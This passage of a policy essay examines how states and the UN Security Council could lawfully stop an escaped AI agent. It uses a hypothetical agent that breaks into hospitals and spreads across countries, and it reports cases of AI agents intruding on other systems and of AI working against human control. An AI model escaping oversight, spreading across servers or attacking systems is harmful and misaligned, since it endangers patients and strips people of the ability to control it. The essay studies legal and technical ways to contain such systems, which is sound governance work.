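The Council authorised force in Korea quickly because the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed it, happened to be boycotting meetings over who should hold China's seat. Even so, the Council waited hours to vote on 27 June while the Indian and Egyptian delegates sought instructions from home. President Truman had already ordered American aircraft and ships to help South Korea.

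In the Kuwait case, much of the delay was deliberate, so the 119 days are a poor measure of how fast the Council could have voted. The Council imposed a trade embargo after four days and let navies enforce it after 23, while the American-led coalition moved its armies to the Gulf. On 29 November the Council authorised the coalition to drive Iraq out, but gave Iraq another 47 days to leave.

How long the Council took to authorise force in Libya depends on the starting date. It took 30 days from the first protests, but only five from the Arab League's request for a no-fly zone on 12 March. French aircraft struck two days after the vote because several air forces had bases within range. Russia and China abstained, and later complained that NATO had used a mandate for protecting civilians to overthrow the government. They have been warier of broad authorisations since, which is another reason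 for A to request authority to use force against only a single machine.

Mali's figure would fall from 338 days to 273 if the count began with the military coup of March 2012. Haiti's would rise by 457 days if it began with the assassination of President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. The main obstacle before the Haiti vote was that no country wanted to lead the mission. Kenya volunteered on 29 July 2023, 295 days after Haiti's request, and the Council authorised the mission 65 days later, but a Kenyan court then delayed the deployment.

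Only the Mali resolution won the votes of all five permanent members. The Soviet Union was absent for Korea, China abstained on Kuwait, and Russia and China abstained on Libya and Haiti. Such authorisations seem to depend less on agreement among the permanent members than on none of them objecting strongly enough to use its veto.

The sample is small and shaped by politics, because the table's five cases exclude every crisis in which a veto, or the expectation of one, prevented authorisation. All five concerned soldiers, rebels or gangs, and the Council has never authorised force against software. The last column is the hardest to apply to an AI agent, because a technician can unplug a server without waiting for military forces to deploy.

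### When a permanent member votes no

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day the Council voted on a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. Eleven members supported it and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it, even though it wouldn't have authorised anyone to use force.

Two days later, the Council used a procedure called Uniting for Peace to refer the matter to the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote. The Assembly created the procedure in November 1950, after the Soviet Union had returned to the Council. If the Council cannot act because its permanent members disagree, any nine Council members can call an emergency special session of the Assembly, which can meet within 24 hours. The referral counts as procedural, so permanent members cannot veto it. A majority of UN members can also request a session. On 2 March, six days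 after the invasion began, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw.

Russia stayed, and the Assembly couldn't make it leave. Under the 1950 resolution, the Assembly can recommend collective measures but can't order them. It may recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a threat to the peace.

This distinction could be decisive for an escaped agent. According to the handbook, the Council has the same powers whichever of the three labels its members choose. But an agent with no state behind it fits most easily under "threat to the peace", the only label under which the Assembly can't recommend force. Even if the hospital deaths amounted to a breach of the peace, lawyers dispute whether an Assembly recommendation could make it lawful to attack a host state that objects. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that coercive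 action is reserved for the Security Council.

The Assembly is more useful when the host state agrees. During the Suez crisis of 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed action by the Council, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force whose first soldiers reached Egypt about two weeks later, with Egypt's consent. For an AI agent, the Assembly could recommend that every government order the data centres on its own territory to disconnect the agent. This wouldn't override any state's sovereignty, because each government would be acting within its own borders. But the agent would keep running wherever a government ignored the recommendation.

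### The Council's speed and an agent's speed

The fastest authorisation in the table, for Korea in 1950, took about 80 hours. Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents after about 58 hours, so a Council acting equally fast would have voted almost a day after the intrusion ended.

A more favourable comparison uses the shortest plausible procedure. Suppose A gets a meeting in 4 hours, its allies agree on a text in another 12, and the other members receive instructions and vote in 8 more. The total is 24 hours, three fewer than A has, so an overnight delay by one foreign ministry would let the agent spread first. These numbers are invented, and the time is sufficient only if A has its evidence ready, no permanent member objects, and B obeys at once.

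The earlier model of watching and disabling can be used to estimate the risk from delay. Suppose the agent has a one per cent chance per hour of doing grave, irreversible harm. The chance of such harm during an 80-hour wait for a vote is 55 per cent, and over the 30 days that authorisation took for Libya, it is almost a certainty. To keep the risk below 10 per cent during an 80-hour wait, the chance of harm must be no more than about 3 per cent a day.

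So the Council is too slow to authorise force against the hospital agent once it starts destroying records, but it may be fast enough for a slower danger. An agent that has hidden in a dozen countries and is acquiring computing power could take weeks to do serious harm. A would also need the Council most in this case, because A would otherwise have to persuade a dozen governments separately.

### What states do while they wait

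States rarely wait for the Council to vote. The quickest lawful alternative is often the host state's consent, which France relied on in Mali. The Council had authorised an African force on 20 December 2012, but planners didn't expect it to fight before September 2013. On 10 January 2013 rebels captured the town of Konna and threatened to move south. Mali's interim president asked France for help, and French aircraft attacked the next day. Consent would be harder to rely on against an autonomous agent running in a dozen countries, because a copy would keep running in any country that refused.

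A state that lacks the host state's consent may be tempted to stretch the right of self-defence. The United States did so in Syria from September 2014, citing the defence of Iraq. Fourteen months later, the Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the Islamic State group, "in compliance with international law", but didn't say that it was acting under Chapter VII. Supporters of the strikes could read the text as approval, while critics could say that it permitted only what was already lawful. Whether or not a broad reading of Article 51 is right in a given case, a state that relies on one to attack a data centre because it fears what an agent will do next gives other states an argument they can use against it.

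A state may also act first and report afterwards, but the report that Article 51 requires doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo on 24 March 1999 without Council authorisation because it expected Russia and China to veto a resolution. Two days later the Council voted 12 to 3 against a draft resolution demanding that the bombing stop. In June it authorised an international force to enter Kosovo, but it never approved the air campaign. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". If A acted as NATO did, it would find out how its attack was judged only after doing the damage, and it might owe B compensation.

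Containing the agent from A's side is much safer legally, because A would be acting on its own territory and would not violate any other state's sovereignty. A can disconnect its hospitals and have its own network operators block traffic from the server in B. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lets a member suspend international services if it immediately notifies the other members. But hospitals that rely on foreign cloud services might lose them, and the agent could route its traffic through another country.

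A may not yet strike, so its remaining option is to keep watching. It may lawfully watch from its own networks, but entering the server to observe the agent raises the question of sovereignty on which Britain and France disagree. Officials would be waiting for a vote, even if they describe this as gathering intelligence, and they should judge the delay by the harm it allows. The evidence is most useful if it helps win that vote, for instance by showing that the agent is spreading through several members' territory.

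These options can be combined. While its ambassador asks for a meeting, A can block the traffic and ask B for consent. If B refuses, A has a better case in the Council.

#### The answer from the Charter

Defenders of the system can point out that the Council is slow only when its members disagree. It condemned the invasion of Kuwait and demanded Iraq's withdrawal within about twelve hours. On 3 April 1982, the day after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, it demanded that Argentina leave. On 12 September 2001, it responded to the previous day's attacks on the United States by recognising the right of self-defence. None of these resolutions authorised a new use of force, but an order to unplug a server has more in common with the demand to Iraq than with the authorisation of war four months later. The table's first-resolution column may therefore be the better guide to timing if B obeys,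 though Iraq and Argentina did not.

The Charter's drafters also foresaw the delay. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Latin American governments feared that a single veto could prevent them from defending one another. Article 51 partly addressed this fear by preserving the right of self-defence "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". Britain relied on it in 1982, when Argentina ignored the Council's demand to withdraw from the Falkland Islands. British forces retook the islands by mid-June without any authorisation to use force.

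This answer works only once the agent is killing patients and A can show an armed attack. At an earlier stage, the agent would be easier to stop, but Article 51 doesn't yet apply. The gap in the Charter is therefore narrower than the table suggests, but it still includes cases where the danger is serious enough that another state's machine needs to be switched off but doesn't yet justify self-defence.

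### AI in the Council in 2026

*Aware but Unwired*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation on 9 September 2026, concluded that the Council understands that AI matters but isn't equipped to deal with it. It identifies five gaps. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, doesn't consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries, and has trouble attributing responsibility. It has barely worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39, and it lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

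The lack of expertise would probably delay A the most. Ambassadors can't assess server logs, and they would be reluctant to rely on A's word, since A wants to act against another country's territory. Attribution would be less of an obstacle than in self-defence, because the Council can determine that a threat exists without naming a culprit. But if some members suspected that B was behind the attack and others blamed the firm, they might well disagree about who should receive the order.

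The center advises the Council to adapt what it has, with regular briefings on AI and clearer thinking about Article 39, because the permanent members don't agree enough to create a new body. Six months earlier, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) found that the Council is "not yet wired for purpose" and recommended a working group that would include people from outside government to help with analysis and information-sharing.

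#### The September meeting

France, which held the presidency, convened a high-level meeting on 23 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering. The Council had discussed AI before, but *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said that losing control of AI fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". The diplomat worried most about a war starting because algorithms reacted to each other.

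Four outside speakers addressed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted rapid reporting, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to exchange warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

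These proposals could shorten detection and tracing, which took most of the time in the Hugging Face case. They would also give the Council evidence from sources other than the state asking for force. None of the four proposals would give the Council a faster way to order a shutdown.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, replied that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports. He told other governments to legislate for their own people. But he favoured some cooperation, which Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) describes as mainly sharing best practices.

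China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The accusation was aimed at the United States, whose cooperation matters most. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed with part of the American position, saying that states should decide on controls at the national level and that any dialogue should rest on consensus between governments (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). France wanted common rules within the UN.

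Kratsios's speech for the United States rejected permanent control over AI development, which is quite different from a one-off order to disconnect a machine that is killing patients. A government that dislikes global regulation might still vote for such an order, especially if the patients were American. The Straits Times reports that Washington and Beijing had also discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. A standing arrangement would save time, but the speech suggests that the United States would resist any that could be used against its own companies.

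#### The November debate

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November. Latvia chose the theme, conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, and its president chaired the debate, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). The debate was mostly about AI in war, peacekeeping and mediation, and less about systems that nobody controls.

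UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that they had a "special duty" to prevent competition over new technology from destabilising international peace. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asks for common ways to evaluate and verify AI risks and insists that humans control the use of force. That principle limits how far a state could automate its response. State A may let software block an agent's traffic within seconds, but in Guterres' view a person should still decide whether to fire a missile at the data centre, even if A doesn't have time to wait for that decision. Javan Online's Persian-language report *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026) says he also urged states to set up direct lines of communication to prevent miscalculation.

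China asked states to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Sada El-Balad's Arabic report *الصين*. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the Charter and the responsibility of states remained as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. These statements would not prevent a Council order against a rogue agent, but neither government offered to make one easier to obtain.

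The more practical development came six days earlier, on 18 November, when a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). If its members agreed before an emergency on what evidence would show that an agent had escaped control, ambassadors could spend the first hours of a crisis working on the text of an order instead of debating whether to believe the logs. The group can't remove a veto or give the Council troops.

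## Agreeing in advance who may act

State A and State B can agree, before any attack on A's hospitals, that B's permission for A to have the agent stopped will take effect as soon as certain conditions are met. An advance authorisation needs four parts: a trigger, somebody to certify that it has occurred, a permitted action, and a review afterwards.

For the hospital agent, the trigger could be that a rented machine in B is breaking into hospitals in A. A technical office staffed by both governments would certify this from network carriers' records, which the agent can't alter. The data-centre company would then suspend that one machine and save its memory. Within a week, a court in B would decide whether the suspension was justified and, if it wasn't, what A owes the customer.

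The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to take "action" to restore the island's constitutional settlement if it broke down and they could not agree on a joint response. The treaty didn't say whether action included armed force, who would certify the breakdown or who would judge the response. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded on 20 July 1974, five days after a Greek-backed coup. The coup's leader fell within days, but Turkish forces advanced again in August and have remained in the north since. Lawyers still disagree about whether permission for armed force given in a treaty remains valid once the host government objects.

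### Consent by silence at sea

Since 2004 the United States has signed eleven ship-boarding agreements to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Under the agreement with Liberia, American officers who suspect a Liberian ship ask Liberia to confirm the ship's nationality and let them board. Liberia can send its own officers, let the Americans board, send officers to board with them or refuse. If it doesn't respond within two hours of acknowledging the request, it counts as having consented. The agreement with the Marshall Islands allows four hours.

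If Liberia does not reply, the officers may inspect the ship's papers, question the crew and search the vessel. If they find weapons, Liberia still has the first right to decide what happens to the ship, its cargo and its crew. Suspicion is enough for such a limited action because the search shows whether the suspicion was right.

A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on crimes against shipping offers a similar arrangement to all its members. A government can declare that its failure to reply within four hours counts as consent, and can withdraw the declaration at any time. A state that searches a ship on an unfounded suspicion may have to pay for the damage.

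In the hospital timeline, the steps other than authorisation take 21 hours. If B acknowledges A's request after an hour and then says nothing for four more, the whole process takes 26 hours instead of 93 and ends 22 hours before the agent would spread. B would also need a domestic law that lets the data-centre company act on its government's silence.

Servers would be harder to cover than ships. A few registries, including those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, account for a large share of the world's merchant fleet. A ship also can't change its flag during a chase, whereas an agent can move to a provider in a country that hasn't signed any agreement. B could also delay by never acknowledging the request, so under an agreement about servers, the time limit should start when the request reaches a contact point that B has promised to staff day and night.

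A silence clause doesn't help if B refuses, and even express permission may go unused. In 2011 Belize allowed the US Navy to board the *Light*, which the US suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. The captain refused and the Americans didn't force their way aboard, though the ship later turned back.

### Turning the veto round

In Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Security Council approved the return of sanctions in advance, so that a later veto couldn't block it. The resolution lifted the Council's earlier sanctions on Iran, but any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism known as "snapback".

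Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions under the ordinary procedure, but the snapback restored the old sanctions unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution.

The mechanism first broke down over who could use it. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore the sanctions, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members replied that the United States no longer had the right to do so, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed, and a proposal to delay their return failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

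Nobody needed to use a veto, but reversing the question still determined the outcome, because Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution to impose the same sanctions. The snapback could change the Council's legal default, but it couldn't make governments accept the result, and both countries joined Iran in denying that the sanctions had lawfully returned.

It also restored sanctions rather than authorising an attack, and 30 days is far too long for the hospital agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar rule that works much faster. One member can demand a surprise inspection in another's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A similar vote on suspending a server would fit within A's 27 hours. But the clause is untested, because no member has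 ever demanded such an inspection.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The snapback was aimed at Iran, which has no veto, but an equivalent for AI would have to bind the United States and China, which both have one. In 1946 the United States proposed something comparable for nuclear weapons.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

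The Soviet Union objected to the order of events and the loss of its veto. It would have had to admit inspectors and halt its secret bomb programme while the United States still had the only bombs. It proposed that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks. The veto was also the Soviet Union's main legal protection in a UN where the United States could usually count on a majority. The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

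Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version, thought the punishment clause only gave Moscow another reason to refuse. He had a point, since punishing a great power would have meant war whatever the voting rules. His committee had relied on warning time instead. A state that seized a nuclear plant would still need many months to build bombs, which would give other states time to respond, whereas the hospital agent gives its victims two days.

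### A draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revives the idea of giving permission to punish violations. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as a threat to human survival.

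Their draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities.

The enforcement clauses let a single member take "protective action" if it has credible evidence that a state or company is building superintelligence or is about to. The member may sabotage the project through a cyber operation, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force, even if the target never joined the agreement.

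The draft treats such action as a last resort. Unless time is short, a member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must limit harm to civilians. The member can't use the operation to seize territory or overthrow a government. It must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the agreement's technical body certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the governing council reviews the action afterwards.

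The draft is much more careful than the Cyprus treaty about what a state may do and when it must stop. But the technical body issues its certificate only at the end, and the attacking state decides for itself whether the danger is real. Requiring a certificate before any military attack, with an exception for reversible measures, would correct this. There would be time to obtain one, because the draft concerns very large training runs, which usually last weeks or months.

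The permission is also weaker against a state that hasn't joined the treaty, because a treaty can't remove a non-member's rights and the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. Attacking such a state would therefore need a separate justification in self-defence, and preventive force has a weak basis in law.

The draft wouldn't cover the hospital agent, which is already running and is not a project to build superintelligence. The draft's limits could still be useful in an agreement about escaped agents, especially the duty to state in advance what would end the operation.

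### Sabotage without common permission

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, without any prior agreement on who may act. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Rivals would begin by spying on a project, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. To make the threat more stable, the three authors want states to explain these steps to each other, build data centres away from cities and find ways to verify what rivals are doing.

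The proposal avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because no state has to give up its veto or trust an international body. But threatening to break the law doesn't make the act legal, and the state that feels threatened decides when to act.

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers similar attacks in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He asks what the United States should do if China is first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human abilities. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests sabotage by infiltrators or cyberattack, and thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". In the passages TechRadar quotes, he calls missiles and bombs "the final option" and the most dangerous one, although the headline makes him sound eager to bomb China.

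TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to deter both sides, so China could make the same threat as the United States, but neither threat would make an attack lawful.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who certifies it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia boarding agreement | Suspicion that a ship carries weapons of mass destruction or related cargo | The searching state; Liberia can refuse | Boarding and search |
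| Iran snapback | Serious failure to keep the nuclear deal | Any state in the deal | Return of earlier sanctions |
| Baruch Plan | Breach of the rules on nuclear energy | An international authority | Punishment, with no veto |
| Draft AI agreement | Credible evidence of a superintelligence project | The state that wants to act | Measures up to military attack |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | A rival's bid for dominance | The state that feels threatened | Nothing in law; states threaten sabotage |

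### False alarms and escalation

When several states can each decide to attack, the most easily alarmed one sets the threshold. Suppose five states watch each other's AI projects, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has crossed the line. If any of them may act alone, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 10 per cent in a year and 64 per cent over ten years. If at least two must reach the same mistaken conclusion in the same year, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent in a year and 4 per cent over ten years.

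Requiring a second signature would cause few additional dangers to be missed. If each of five states has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a real project, at least one will notice it 99.8 per cent of the time, and at least two 97 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation holds only if the states judge independently. Allies often share intelligence and can therefore make the same mistake, so a second signature is most useful when it comes from a state with its own sources.

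A mistaken attack on a data centre could provoke a nuclear-armed state to retaliate, which could kill millions of people over a project that was never dangerous. Supporters of strong enforcement can argue that even a small probability of superintelligence could justify an attack, because missing a real one might destroy humanity while a false alarm destroys a data centre. That comparison omits both the risk of retaliation and the less drastic measures available. If an inspection or a temporary shutdown would settle the question, a small probability justifies that measure rather than an attack.

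The evidence may also be poor, because inspectors can't find superintelligence by searching a ship, as they could with missiles. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can't reliably tell how close a project is. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but an improvement in algorithms might leave no visible sign. A reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defends deterrence despite this uncertainty. A more practical threshold might be AI that does AI research with little human help. Spies have a better chance of detecting this than of recognising superintelligence. But companies already automate part of their research, so states would still have to agree how much automation to allow.

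Escalation is harder to control when attacks are secret. The draft agreement calls for a public statement of limited aims to reassure the target, but an attacker can't make that statement about a covert cyberattack, which works only while nobody admits to it. The target could mistake sabotage of its power supply for the start of a war, and no reviewing body could examine an operation that the attacker denies. Any advance permission should therefore exclude covert attacks, even though they tend to do less immediate damage than missiles.

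Permission to act against an escaped agent is easier to verify because someone can trace the agent's traffic to a machine, suspend that machine and inspect it. If the alarm was false, the company can restart the machine.

### Preparing the response

An agreement between governments is of little use if companies and agencies haven't prepared for it. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, which would supply the trigger for action. They also want developers to write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider compulsory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and share information about computing resources. These steps would speed up detection and decisions, but none would give A authority over a machine in B.

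Gruetzemacher's framework matches the response to the danger more closely. It has three classes of severity and distinguishes deliberate action by an AI against human control from accidents, such as several systems interacting too fast for people to supervise.

| Class | AI working against human control | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
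| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing power |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost, to prevent an existential disaster | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

Accidents call for circuit breakers, automatic measures that operators can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. A hostile AI adapts to each measure, so responders would instead escalate deliberately, and the stronger steps would need authorisation at the national security level. He also expects officials to authorise a drastic shutdown more readily if hospitals and food suppliers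 have prepared for it.

The hard part is deciding which column applies. Even OpenAI took weeks to explain why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a joint office should not have to establish intent before it can order a Class 0 isolation. A circuit breaker can stop the machine first, and investigators can then determine whether the AI was hostile before anyone considers Class 1.

Such measures could fit into China's existing general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases, in which officials prepare for emergencies and try to prevent them, monitor for early signs, respond, and rebuild. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI and divide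 incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

Zhang and colleagues want China to require frontier safety policies, in which developers promise specific precautions if their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Developers would set the capability thresholds during the preparedness phase and test their models against them during the monitoring phase. A framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release.

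Such a policy is a small advance authorisation that a company gives itself, with a trigger and a permitted action. It doesn't need a foreign government's consent because the company is restricting its own model. But the company also decides whether the trigger has been met, and it has a commercial reason to find that its model falls just short. Outside evaluators could correct that. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so they leave open who would take charge once an agent had crossed a border.

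Reporting deadlines could also use up the time that advance permission saves. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital agent also needs two days to spread, so if a cross-border agreement used such a report as its trigger, permission might take effect just as the agent left.

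### The US–China incident channel

The closest thing to an official arrangement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is a channel for reporting incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the effort started poorly in 2024, when American officials went to Switzerland hoping to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the danger as largely theoretical and turned to export controls. That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

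On 21 September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a joint proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi approved a channel at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The Americans call the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese call it AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

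Neither statement lets one country act on the other's territory or requires the country that receives an alert to do anything. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or which incidents would qualify.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different triggers for notification. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expects notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shut down by an accidental AI cyberattack. Triolo's version would give earlier warning but produce far more alerts. It would suit routine exchanges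 between technical staff, with ministers alerted only when an incident meets Chan's threshold.

Triolo also points out that both governments first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a government may have nothing to pass on, as in the Medicare case, where the operator itself learned of the access weeks later.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two of them would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when they would apply.

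US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. If it holds, it would rule out authorising automatic missile launches in advance, but not authorising a data centre to suspend a machine.

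Even a well-run channel would save only part of the time. In the hospital case, suppose A spends 24 of the 72 hours for authorisation reaching and convincing the right officials in B, and B's court takes the other 48. If the channel cuts the first part to 2 hours, the whole response still takes 71 hours, which is too late because the agent spreads after 48 hours. If B's law also lets a certified alert trigger a temporary suspension within 4 hours, with the court reviewing it afterwards, the response takes 27 hours.

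The United States and China could adopt such a rule without accepting foreign raids or an international regulator, because each would order the suspension on its own territory. They would still have to decide whose evidence to believe. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
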